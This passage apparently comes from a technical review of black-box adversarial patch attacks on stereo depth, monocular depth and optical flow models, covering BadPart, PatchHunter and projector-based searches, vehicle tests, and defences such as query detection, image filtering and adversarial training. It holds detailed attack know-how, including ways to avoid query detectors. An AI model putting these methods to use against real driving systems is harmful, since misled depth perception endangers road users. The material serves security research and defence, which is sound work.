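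After every 16 patterns, the attacker subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.10, a reward of 0.65 becomes +1.5 and a reward of 0.40 becomes −1. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, then makes the options in the better patterns more likely and limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. The search runs for 50 batches, or 800 steps, though the rewards level off after about 400 steps. The final patch uses the best pattern from the whole search.

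Scoring a pattern takes one query per stereo pair, so a single search step can take many queries. Liu and colleagues don't state how many pairs they use for each pattern. The search would take 800 queries with one pair per pattern and 80,000 with 100, so nobody can compare its query count directly with BadPart's.

It's also unclear whether the search needs reinforcement learning. If an attacker drew 800 patterns at random from the 44,000, the chance of including at least one of the best 1 percent would be over 99.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰). Liu and colleagues don't report a random baseline, but they did try a genetic search, which scored 0.863 on PSMNet and 0.667 on LightStereo, compared with 0.842 and 0.796 for reinforcement learning. These results support their conclusion that the list of patterns matters more than the search algorithm.

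### What the search found

Liu and colleagues ran the search separately against nine stereo models, using the 200 training pairs in the KITTI 2015 stereo dataset, and scored the resulting patches on its 200 test pairs.

| Model | Cut-outs | Repeated blocks | Texture | Share of patch pixels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocha | none | yes | waves | 0.896 |
| FastACVNet | dense | yes | solid white | 0.860 |
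| RAFT-Stereo | dense | yes | leopard print | 0.858 |
| PSMNet | dense | yes | zebra | 0.842 |
| WStereo | dense | yes | gradient | 0.825 |
| StereoBase | none | yes | waves | 0.799 |
| LightStereo | dense | yes | gradient | 0.796 |
| Monster | dense | yes | solid white | 0.748 |
| Unimatch | dense | no | solid black | 0.620 |

These scores are high for such simple patterns. Liu and colleagues optimised the pixels of one patch with full access to PSMNet, targeting its first stage, and it scored 0.696 on that model. A zebra pattern with holes did more damage, even though the patch had 150 × 300 × 3 = 135,000 adjustable colour values and was optimised with exact gradients.

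Each patch covers about 9.4 percent of the image, three to nine times the share that Cheng and colleagues give for BadPart's patches. When Liu and colleagues shrank the pixel-optimised PSMNet patch to 100 × 200 pixels, its score fell from 0.696 to 0.213. They didn't repeat this test with PatchHunter's patterns on KITTI, so PatchHunter's scores don't show how well a patch of BadPart's size would work.

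Liu and colleagues' baselines all optimise pixels with exact gradients. They did not run BadPart, or any other query-based pixel search, against these models, so their results don't show whether searching over patterns works better than searching over pixels when both attacks can only query the model.

Only five of the nine patterns in the table have all three traits that the paper describes as common to them all: dense cut-outs, repeated blocks and no blur. Of the other four, two have no cut-outs, including Mocha's, which scored highest. The one for WStereo is slightly blurred, and the one for Unimatch, a solid black patch, has no repeated blocks. However, every pattern does repeat in some way, since the holes in the Unimatch patch form a regular grid.

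The three traits aren't sufficient either. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues combined all three with a plain black-to-white gradient in each block and varied only the gradient's direction. Scores ranged from 0.185 to 0.788 on Mocha and from 0.006 to 0.486 on Unimatch. An attacker who knew about the traits but couldn't query the model might easily choose a pattern that hardly worked.

### Repetition, gaps and false matches

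Repetition misleads stereo models the same way it misleads FlowNetC, by making several shifts match about equally well. Suppose a surface 10 metres away has a true disparity of 35 pixels and a pattern that repeats every 15 pixels. Shifts of 20 and 50 pixels then match almost as well as the correct one. With the simulated cameras, those shifts correspond to distances of about 17 and 7 metres.

Liu and colleagues suggest that cut-outs disrupt a later stage. Stereo models rely on neighbouring pixels usually having similar disparities to smooth out bad matches. In a patch with holes, the true disparity jumps between the patch and the background every 15 pixels, so smoothing mixes the two. In tests on PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and LightStereo, removing or weakening any one of the three traits lowered the scores. The traits therefore matter for those patterns, but the researchers didn't test which stage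 each one disrupts.

*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested how repeating textures on a patch affect the distance RAFT-Stereo estimates for it. In one scene, with the patch 7 metres away, plain repetition gave an estimate of 7.1 metres. Regular gaps in one direction raised the estimate to 7.2 or 12.7 metres, depending on the direction, and a grid of gaps in both directions raised it to 14.1 metres.

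Repetition alone was therefore not enough in this test, although patterns without cut-outs did well on Mocha and StereoBase. These results don't contradict each other, because the patches, textures and models all differed. The gaps in *DepthVanish* are part of the printed surface, whereas PatchHunter's holes reveal whatever is behind the patch. A change in true depth therefore can't be the only reason gaps help, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out the underlying theory.

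*DepthVanish* uses exact gradients rather than queries. Its final method optimises the texture and the gaps together, with one term that pushes each value towards black or white and another that favours smooth areas. It is relevant to black-box attacks because a fixed grid of gaps produced much of the attack's effect before any optimisation.

The pattern Liu and colleagues made for Mocha also visibly distorted the output of all three older, non-neural stereo algorithms they tested. This suggests the weakness lies in stereo matching itself, not in how particular networks learned to do it.

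None of this necessarily applies to single-image depth models, which have no second image to match and so can't detect that the background shifts by a different amount from the patch. A striped or perforated patch might still mislead such a model, for instance if its fine texture looked like distant scenery, but this would be a separate effect that an attacker would have to test.

PatchHunter succeeded against RAFT-Stereo, a stereo version of the flow model RAFT, although RAFT largely withstood repeated patterns in tests by Schrodi and colleagues. Patch size may partly explain the difference. Schrodi and colleagues used discs 102 or 153 pixels wide, while the standard stereo patch was 300 pixels wide, nearly three times the width of RAFT's 106-pixel receptive field.

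### Transfer between stereo models

An attacker who can't query the target can run the PatchHunter search on a substitute model and hope the pattern transfers. Nine models give 72 ordered pairs of substitute and target. Liu and colleagues compared the patterns with pixel-optimised patches, each targeting one of the four stages of stereo matching.

| Attack | Pairs below 0.1 | Pairs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
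| Pixels, feature extraction | 85% | 3% |
| Pixels, matching costs | 92% | 0% |
| Pixels, smoothing of costs | 100% | 0% |
| Pixels, final disparity | 100% | 0% |
| PatchHunter | 0% | 60% |

The pixel-optimised patches almost never transferred, but every PatchHunter pattern had some effect on every model. Searching on several substitute models at once can improve transfer further. A pattern found on PSMNet alone scored 0.332 on Mocha, while one found on PSMNet, WStereo and RAFT-Stereo together scored 0.702.

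Repetition probably explains much of the difference. When Liu and colleagues used gradients to optimise a single small block and tiled it across the patch, the share of pairs below 0.1 fell to 19–29 percent, depending on the stage. Pixel optimisation can therefore transfer much better if the attacker first imposes a useful structure.

This weakens the case for querying stereo models. Poor transfer is the best argument for querying single-image depth models, but a pattern that exploits stereo matching in general may need no queries to the target. The transferred errors may often be small, though. Liu and colleagues report only that the average disparity error was above 3 pixels in every transfer test on KITTI.

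### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Liu and colleagues next tested the patterns in CARLA, the driving simulator that Zheng and colleagues used for their car textures. A simulated vehicle approached each patch from 10 metres to 2 metres in four road scenes, producing about 170 stereo pairs per scene. The patterns scored between 0.414 and 0.755 against the models they were made for. In one suburban scene, the scores stayed above 0.2 at 8 to 10 metres, in heavy rain and fog, and when the patch was at a 45-degree angle.

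For the physical test, the researchers mounted two industrial cameras 0.3 metres apart on a small unmanned vehicle, at about the height of an SUV. The vehicle drove towards two printed patches, one patterned and one pixel-optimised, each about a metre across. The pixel-optimised patch was a strong baseline because they had tiled it and trained it to tolerate changes in viewpoint. They processed the images with Mocha and Monster.

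| Distance to the patches | Pixel-optimised patch | Patterned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| 4–6 m | 0.072 | 0.672 |
| 6–8 m | 0.039 | 0.373 |
| 8–10 m | 0.082 | 0.223 |

The patterned patch did much better than the pixel-optimised patch at every distance, and in shade it scored 0.428 compared with 0.046. But its effect shrank quickly with distance, so it was weakest where a moving car would still have room to brake.

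For the vehicle test, the researchers assembled the patterned patch by hand from the three common traits, rather than taking it directly from a search against Mocha or Monster. They tried four textures, which scored between 0.602 and 0.739. The test is good evidence that printed patterns of this kind can mislead stereo models, but it is weaker evidence about the search, because the attack didn't depend on querying those models.

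Liu and colleagues had no lidar, so their reference values also came from the depth models. They coloured in the patches on the recorded images with colours that were rare in the scene and treated the model's new estimate as the truth, so any error in that estimate affects the scores. The test did not measure whether a driving system would brake or steer differently.

Liu and colleagues justify assuming query access by citing the same 2021 report on Tesla's depth network that Cheng and colleagues cite. That network used a single camera, so the report is even weaker evidence for query access to a stereo system.

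### Patterns of light

Testing printed patches directly during a search would require thousands of prints. A projector can switch patterns almost instantly, which makes it practical to test each one in the real scene.

Daimo and Ono (2023), in *Projection-Based Physical Adversarial Attack for Monocular Depth Estimation*, used a projector to make objects look farther away to a single-image depth model. They searched for patterns without access to the model's internals, using an evolutionary method that reduces computing time by mixing quick, rough evaluations with more accurate ones. They ran the search in a computer graphics simulation, then projected the resulting patterns onto real objects. The patterns misled the model in both settings but worked less well on the real objects. Kusakabe and colleagues, a team that includes Ono, attribute this to reflectance, ambient light and camera noise,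 which are difficult to simulate.

Their own attack removes the simulation. For each candidate, they project the pattern onto the object, photograph the scene, run the depth model on the photograph and compare the result with a target depth map. The target is the depth map of the same scene without the object. If R is the region of the object, the search minimises

f(δ) = Σ |D_est − D_target|, summed over the pixels in R

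where δ is the projected pattern, D_est the estimated depth and D_target the depth in the target map. A perfect score of zero would mean that the object had vanished from the depth map. The camera and projector are inside the loop, so their distortions and noise affect every score, and the search can adapt to them.

The search uses an evolution strategy called sep-CMA-ES, which keeps a normal distribution over patterns instead of the single current pattern that BadPart keeps. The distribution has an average colour for each position and a measure of how much each value should vary. In each round, called a generation, the method draws about 30 patterns and ranks them by score. It then moves the average towards the best patterns and adjusts the amount of variation, so that values whose changes have helped can vary more. Ordinary CMA-ES also tracks how every pair of values varies together, which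 for 10,000 values would mean about 50 million numbers. The "sep" (separable) version leaves out the pairs and tracks one number per value.

The number of patterns in a generation depends on the number of adjustable values n:

λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋

Kusakabe and colleagues used between 28 and 32 patterns per generation, which implies that they searched over roughly 3,000 to 16,000 values. Their search is therefore about as large as BadPart's with its smallest patch, so restricting the patterns doesn't make it smaller. Daimo and Ono had reduced the number of values by combining a few local patterns. Kusakabe and colleagues also ran the older search algorithm on the real scene, where it removed less of the object than their own did.

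This comparison used 28 patterns in each of 900 generations, or 25,200 evaluations for each method. The largest search, against the small version of Depth Anything v2, used 32 patterns in each of 1,700 generations, or 54,400 evaluations. Each evaluation required a new projection and a new photograph. Assuming one second per evaluation, the largest search would take about 15 hours.

### How much of the object disappeared

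Kusakabe and colleagues measure success with a presence rate, which is 1 if the object fully appears in the depth map and 0 if the estimate matches the background. For each pixel, they divide the distance between the estimate and the background by the original distance between the object and the background, then average over the region. If an object at 2 metres stands in front of a wall at 3 metres and the model places it at 2.7 metres, the rate is 0.3.

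Against Depth Anything v2, the attack lowered a locker's presence rate to 0.312, meaning that the estimated depth had moved, on average, about two-thirds of the way to the wall. Most of the locker merged with the wall in the depth map, but its edges remained visible.

The other experiments used a model from 2016. In its output, a sofa disappeared except for an armrest that the projector did not light, and the left half of a gas stove disappeared too. The most informative test compared a search in simulation with one on the real scene. The pattern optimised in simulation made the right half of a locker disappear in the simulator, but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real locker. The pattern optimised on the real scene worked about as well in reality as the other had in simulation. Both searches used the same optimiser, so this is fairly direct evidence that the simulation caused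 the weaker effect.

The real scene was a one-twelfth-scale model room. A depth model trained on full-sized rooms may respond differently to miniature furniture, and projected light is easier to control over a few centimetres than across a street. Kusakabe and colleagues optimised each pattern for one object seen by one camera and did not test it elsewhere, so an attacker might have to optimise a new pattern if the camera moved or the lighting changed.

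A projector can't darken a surface, and it can't brighten one much if the surroundings are already bright. The projected patterns were also plainly visible. The search starts from white light at full brightness, but Kusakabe and colleagues don't report a score for that light alone, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from strong lighting.

Wen, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *DepthCloak* that digital patches can also blur or lose details when projected onto vehicles, so they simplified their patterns to shades of grey. A search on the real scene should account for this loss automatically, because details that the projector can't reproduce won't improve the score.

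### Physical attacks without patches or projectors

Several other black-box attacks on single-image depth work through the physical scene. In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues placed common three-dimensional objects in driving scenes to disturb the perspective cues that depth models use. They report that this raised the average depth error by more than 14 metres. When they connected the depth model to a simulated driving system, the attack led to faulty lane changes, sudden braking and collisions.

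*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) puts optical lenses in front of the camera. This changes the whole image and requires access to the victim's camera, whereas a patch only has to be in view. At a conference in Vienna in October 2025, Sun, Shi and colleagues presented *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack*, a physical, three-dimensional black-box attack for autonomous driving.

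These attacks show that an attacker can disturb a model's depth estimates through a camera without knowing its parameters. They aren't evidence that BadPart's patches would still work when printed, because the patches, unlike large objects and lenses, depend on accurately reproducing thousands of small colour differences.

### What each search gives up

The three searches make different compromises between freedom, cost and realism.

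| | BadPart | PatchHunter | Kusakabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | single-image depth, optical flow | stereo depth | single-image depth |
| What the search adjusts | 9,747 to 30,000 colour values | 9 attributes, about 44,000 patterns | roughly 3,000 to 16,000 colour values of light |
| Size of the search | up to 1,000,000 queries | 800 patterns, each on an unstated number of stereo pairs | 24,000 to 54,400 photographs |
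| New scenes | yes, 100 from KITTI | yes, 200 from KITTI | not tested |
| Physical evidence | none | printed patch and a small vehicle | projector and a model room |

PatchHunter's search is short because its list is built around features already known to cause trouble for stereo matching, namely repetition, weak texture and sudden changes in depth. But the search can't find anything outside that list. BadPart requires no theory of why the target fails, and it can produce almost any pattern that fits in its square, except one with holes.

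To adapt PatchHunter to single-image depth, an attacker could keep the search and use BadPart's depth error as the reward, but they would need a different list of patterns. The surface of a car and the road beneath it both influence these models, so rust, dirt and road markings would be reasonable candidates. However, no established set of patterns misleads single-image models in general, the way repetition misleads matching. If the list left out the patterns that work, extending the search from 80 steps to 800 would not help.

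Testing on the real scene could make any of these searches more realistic, but it takes much longer when the pattern must work across many scenes. BadPart learns from 100 images, which a computer can load instantly. If Kusakabe and colleagues had scored each of their 54,400 patterns in ten rooms, they would have needed 544,000 photographs. At one per second, that would have taken more than six days, not counting the time to move the equipment.

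## Defences and how far they carry over

The operator of a depth or flow model can try to interrupt the search for a patch, remove a finished patch from the image, or train the model to resist it. Researchers developed most of these defences for image classifiers, and some need a class label to work. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues knew of no defence built for query-based patch attacks on depth or flow models. They tested two classification defences, one that monitors queries and one that filters images.

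### Recognising a search by its queries

A query-based attacker usually submits thousands of images that are almost the same. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, used this similarity to detect attacks on classifiers. Their software processes each incoming image as follows:

1. It rounds the colour values to a coarser scale, so that very faint changes disappear.
2. It joins the rows of the image into one long sequence and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for large images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs of 20.
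3. It converts each run into a number with a one-way hash function, which an attacker can't reverse.
4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier images. If more than a set number of the 50 match, for instance 25, it treats the image as part of an attack.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries each. Blacklight detected all five, usually within two to six queries. For four of them, it recognised more than 90 percent of the queries. When the operator refused to answer recognised queries, no attack succeeded. Li and colleagues preferred this to banning accounts, because a banned attacker can switch accounts. Refusing a single query also does little harm to an ordinary user whose picture happens to match.

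In its basic form, BadPart should be easy to recognise, because 21 of the 26 queries in each step show the same training image with the same patch, differing only inside one small square. In a 320 × 1024 image, even the largest of these squares affects only about 1,100 of the 983,000 runs, or 0.1 percent. By this calculation, which is not from either paper, two such queries would usually have identical fingerprints.

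Cheng and colleagues varied their queries to avoid matches and report a detection rate of 0 percent at every budget they tested, up to 800,000 queries. They argue that a universal attack doesn't depend on similar images. But BadPart's gradient estimates do depend on them, because each one compares small changes to the patch on a single image. The zero rate therefore probably comes from varying the queries, not from the attack being universal. A detection rate for unvaried queries would settle the question, but they don't report one.

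The table compares the depth error on Monodepth2 in ordinary runs with the error in the Blacklight test, both for 2 percent patches.

| Queries | Ordinary run (m) | With Blacklight (m) | Queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19.44 | 20.28 | 0% |
| 200,000 | 45.21 | 36.87 | 0% |
| 400,000 | 81.10 | 73.27 | 0% |
| 800,000 | 89.32 | 88.87 | 0% |

According to Cheng and colleagues, the defence did not affect the attack's performance. With the defence, the error was about 8 metres lower at 200,000 and 400,000 queries. Varying the queries may have slowed the search, but two ordinary runs can differ by as much.

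Newer query detectors have similar problems. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, examined several detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, including some whose developers had claimed complete robustness. They found both shared and individual weaknesses, and an attack tailored to these detectors lowered detection rates substantially. Randomly cropping and resizing the inputs reduced the attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percent. These tests used faint noise, not visible patches.

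Random cropping would be harder to use in a depth service than in a classifier. A classifier can return the same label for a slightly cropped picture, but a depth map has to line up with the original image. Enlarging a crop also makes objects look closer, so the operator would have to correct the distances.

False alarms could also be more common. Li and colleagues had to use longer runs for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because its images share large black backgrounds. A user who sends fixed-camera video to a depth service also submits many frames with the same background. An optical flow model takes two consecutive frames in every query, so even normal queries contain similar images. Before relying on the detector, an operator would have to measure how often it rejects ordinary video.

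### Limits on access

The operator can also use measures that don't depend on matching images, such as limiting how many images each user submits, returning less precise maps, or looking for accounts that behave unusually. Cheng and colleagues didn't test any of these, so the estimates here use BadPart's published query counts.

With a limit of 1,000 images a day, 50,000 queries would take 50 days instead of the 14 hours needed at one query per second, and 300,000 queries would take 300 days. BadPart's universal patch had barely affected Monodepth2 after 10,000 queries, so a daily limit could keep an attacker's patch nearly harmless for more than a week. But Li and colleagues assume that a determined attacker controls many accounts, and 50 accounts would cut the 50 days to one. The limit would also inconvenience honest customers, since 1,000 frames make only 40 seconds of video at 25 frames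 per second.

Reducing the precision of a model's outputs may be a weaker defence than it seems. Suppose a service rounds every depth to the nearest metre, and the predicted depths inside an 80 × 80 patch are spread evenly between 10 and 12 metres. If a colour change moves all 6,400 pixels 1 centimetre further away, about 64 of them cross a rounding boundary and increase by a full metre, so the average still rises by 1 centimetre, as it would without rounding. Rounding hides the change only if most pixels have nearly the same depth and none is close to a boundary.

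A service could instead rescale every depth map to a fixed range. This would hide the distance in metres, but an attacker could still tell whether the patch's predicted depth had changed relative to the rest of the scene. The Google portrait model probably returned relative depths, and BadPart still changed its output. Some attacks might work even if a service returned almost no detail, since HardBeat succeeded on some pairs of classes using only labels.

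An operator could monitor each account for images that show the same scene, even if their exact pixel values differ. This might reveal repetition that a fingerprint misses. At 26 queries per step, a search with 300,000 queries submits each of the five validation images about 11,500 times and each of the 100 training images about 2,400 times. Few ordinary customers would send the same 105 street scenes for days. This monitoring is untested against BadPart, and the attacker could use more images or spread them over several accounts.

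All of these measures require an operator who controls access to the model. Nobody can count or refuse queries when the attacker runs a private copy, whether of Google's portrait model or of a depth network extracted from a car. A defence then has to work against the finished patch.

### Filtering the image

The other defence Cheng and colleagues tried is local gradient smoothing (LGS), which Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed for classifiers in 2019. It assumes that colours change more sharply in a patch than in most of a photograph. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the model gradient that an attacker estimates.

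In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues describe how LGS works. The software divides the image into overlapping blocks, here 16 × 16 pixels, and adds up the colour changes in each. If the total exceeds a threshold, it darkens the block by multiplying each pixel by

1 − 15g

where g is the strength of the colour change at that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the whole image. A pixel with g = 0.02 keeps 70 percent of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.07 turns black.

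Local gradients smoothing (LGS) can alter sharp edges that are not part of an attack, and street scenes have many of them. When Cheng and colleagues applied LGS to clean images, it altered an average of 25.2 percent of the image area and changed the models' predictions by an average of 23.3 percent. They concluded that these changes made LGS impractical.

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) degraded the flow models' predictions more than the depth models'. It altered about 19 percent of the image for the three flow models and 30 percent for the four depth models, but the average prediction error was 32 percent for flow and 17 percent for depth. This is probably because LGS removes fine texture, which flow models need to match points between frames.

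Cheng and colleagues report only this loss of accuracy on clean images, not how much LGS reduces the error from a BadPart patch, so the defence could still be useful to an operator who can accept less accurate maps.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested LGS and inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP) on seven flow networks. ILP uses second derivatives to find suspicious pixels, checks each one again, and fills them in with colours from the surrounding area.

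The evaluation used ordinary patches, 100 pixels wide, optimised against the undefended networks, and then new patches optimised with knowledge of the defence. Both kinds were optimised using exact gradients, with approximations for the steps of the defence that have no usable gradient.

The first two columns of numbers in the table give the average end-point error on clean KITTI frames. The others show how much each network's predicted flow outside the patch area changed when the patch was added. All values are in pixels.

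| Network | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, LGS | Patch effect, no defence | Patch effect, LGS, ordinary patch | Patch effect, LGS, patch made for LGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
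| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

LGS helped only FlowNetC, and much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for the defence. ILP did slightly less harm than LGS on clean frames, but a patch designed to defeat it still moved FlowNetC's flow by 55.26 pixels. Widening the network's receptive field, as Schrodi and colleagues did in Robust FlowNetC, worked far better than either filter.

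For the other six networks, patches had a larger effect with the defence than without it. This is partly because of how Scheurer and colleagues measured the effect. On a clean frame, LGS darkens edges all over the image and makes the flow less accurate. When a patch has very strong edges, LGS can darken mostly the patch and leave the rest of the image intact. The flow there then changes a lot, possibly for the better, but they counted any change as harm.

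Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a hand-drawn checkerboard, which moved RAFT's flow by 0.19 pixels without a defence and by 1.45 with LGS. The higher values for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer therefore don't prove that a patch damages the defended networks more. The error that LGS causes on clean frames is clearer evidence against the filter. It added 0.79 pixels of error to RAFT's predictions, while an ordinary patch moved the undefended network's flow by only 0.33.

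These results don't directly show how the filters would perform against BadPart, because Scheurer and colleagues excluded the patch area when measuring error, and BadPart measures error only there. They also limit their conclusion to defences that detect and remove patches, and expect that more specialised methods could protect optical flow.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tests its defence for optical flow against faint noise added to the first frame and optimised in ten steps with exact gradients, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence works against patches.

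### Guarantees without a label

Some defences for classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee that no patch up to a certain size can change the result. One is PatchCleanser, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2022. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, PatchCleanser moves a mask over every position in the image and checks where the predicted class changes. If the mask covers the whole patch, that copy of the image no longer contains the attack. This can work because masking usually doesn't change the correct label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when a grey square hides one ear.

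A depth map is less stable under masking. The mask hides the surface whose distance the model has to estimate, and it can also slightly change the estimates elsewhere. Suppose a pixel has an estimated depth of 20.0 metres in the original image and 19.6, 20.3 and 20.8 metres in three masked copies. The four values differ even though nobody has attacked the image. The defender would have to decide how much variation is normal, and an attacker could cause errors within that range without being detected.

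Other classifier defences also depend on labels. SentiNet looks for the part of an image most responsible for the predicted class, and a method based on digital watermarking uses the predicted label to locate the patch. Cheng and colleagues excluded both for this reason.

A guarantee for a depth model M would have to be in units of distance. For an image x, it could require that

|M(x′)ᵢ − M(x)ᵢ| ≤ τ

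for every patch of up to h × h pixels, every position of the patch and every pixel i outside it, where x′ is the image with the patch and τ is the largest error the operator can accept. For flow, the end-point error would replace the difference in depth. A single τ might not suit every use, since an error of 2 metres matters more at 10 metres than at 80.

This guarantee would not cover any of the errors in BadPart's main results, because they all lie inside the patch. To cover them, it would also have to compare the estimated distance inside the patch with the true distance of the surface the patch is on. A patch pasted into an image file has no such surface, so the guarantee would have to define the correct distance there.

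Another type of classifier defence makes many predictions, each from a small part of the image, and takes the most common label. A small patch appears in only a few parts and can change only a few votes. For depth, the median could replace the vote. Suppose nine partial views give these estimates for one pixel, in metres:

17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 26

In a hypothetical example, nine views give depth estimates with a median of 20 metres, and the third and seventh values in sorted order are 19 and 22 metres. If a patch can affect at most two views, the new median must lie between 19 and 22 metres, whatever the patch looks like. This is not a published defence, but it shows that a guarantee doesn't strictly need a label.

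Cheng and colleagues rejected this type of defence because depth and flow models need the whole scene to predict accurately. If the nine estimates ranged from 5 to 60 metres, the guaranteed interval would probably be too wide to be useful.

### Training the model on patches

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a model's training data so the model learns to give the right answer despite the attack. Many depth models are self-supervised. They learn without measured distances, by using their depth estimates to reconstruct one video frame from another. In 2023, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues published an adversarial training method to defend such models against physical attacks. Their 2024 BadPart experiments used publicly released models, none trained with this method, so they don't show whether a model trained with it would resist BadPart.

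In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training on three stereo models. At each training step, they optimised a patch with exact gradients for 20 rounds and trained the model on the result. PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo no longer gave usable predictions, and lowering the learning rate did not solve the problem. Mocha still worked well on clean images, but PatchHunter's earlier patterns still fooled it. Generating new PatchHunter patterns at every training step would have been too slow, because each search takes hundreds of steps.

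They then tried a method that needed less compute. They generated random patterns that always had dense cut-outs, repeated blocks and no blur, and fine-tuned each model on them for 6,000 steps. Afterwards, they reran PatchHunter on the fine-tuned models. The table gives the share of pixels with a wrong disparity.

| Model | Original pattern, before fine-tuning | Original pattern, after | New pattern, after | No patch, after |
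|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.842 | 0.019 | 0.337 | 0.023 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0.858 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.055 |
| Mocha | 0.896 | 0.052 | 0.285 | 0.047 |

The original patterns stopped working almost completely. The new search found other patterns that still caused errors, such as a chessboard with widely spaced holes, which the training had not included. The best new patterns were only 32 to 40 percent as effective as the old ones had been. That is a substantial improvement, at least against an attacker who stays within PatchHunter's list of pattern types, although Liu and colleagues present the result as a failure to generalise. They acknowledge that an attacker could add new types to the list.

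Fine-tuning might help less against BadPart than against PatchHunter. PatchHunter chooses from about 44,000 patterns with known traits, so the defender can generate similar ones for training. BadPart can change every pixel separately, so its patches can't be described by a short list of traits. The defender might have to run a pixel search throughout training, which takes a lot of computation with queries but much less with the exact gradients that a model's developer has.

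Liu and colleagues also suggest combining cameras with lidar, whose direct distance measurements could correct a false estimate. This would make the vehicle more expensive, and they did not test the combination.

### Which defences have faced a query-based search

Two of the defences discussed here have been tested against an attacker who searched for a patch by querying the defended system. Blacklight failed to detect BadPart on Monodepth2 and FlowNet2. Fine-tuning on patterns reduced PatchHunter's effect on three stereo models but did not eliminate it. Neither defence has been tested against the other attack, so nobody can yet compare the two.

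The image filters would be easy to test in the same way. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer and colleagues recommend treating a model and its defence as one new model, measuring its accuracy on clean images, and attacking it with full knowledge of the defence. They had to work around operations in LGS and ILP that block exact gradients. A query-based attacker doesn't have this problem, because the outputs of a filtered service already include the filter's effect. BadPart could therefore run unchanged against such a service, although darkened pixels might make many of its test patterns give the same score.
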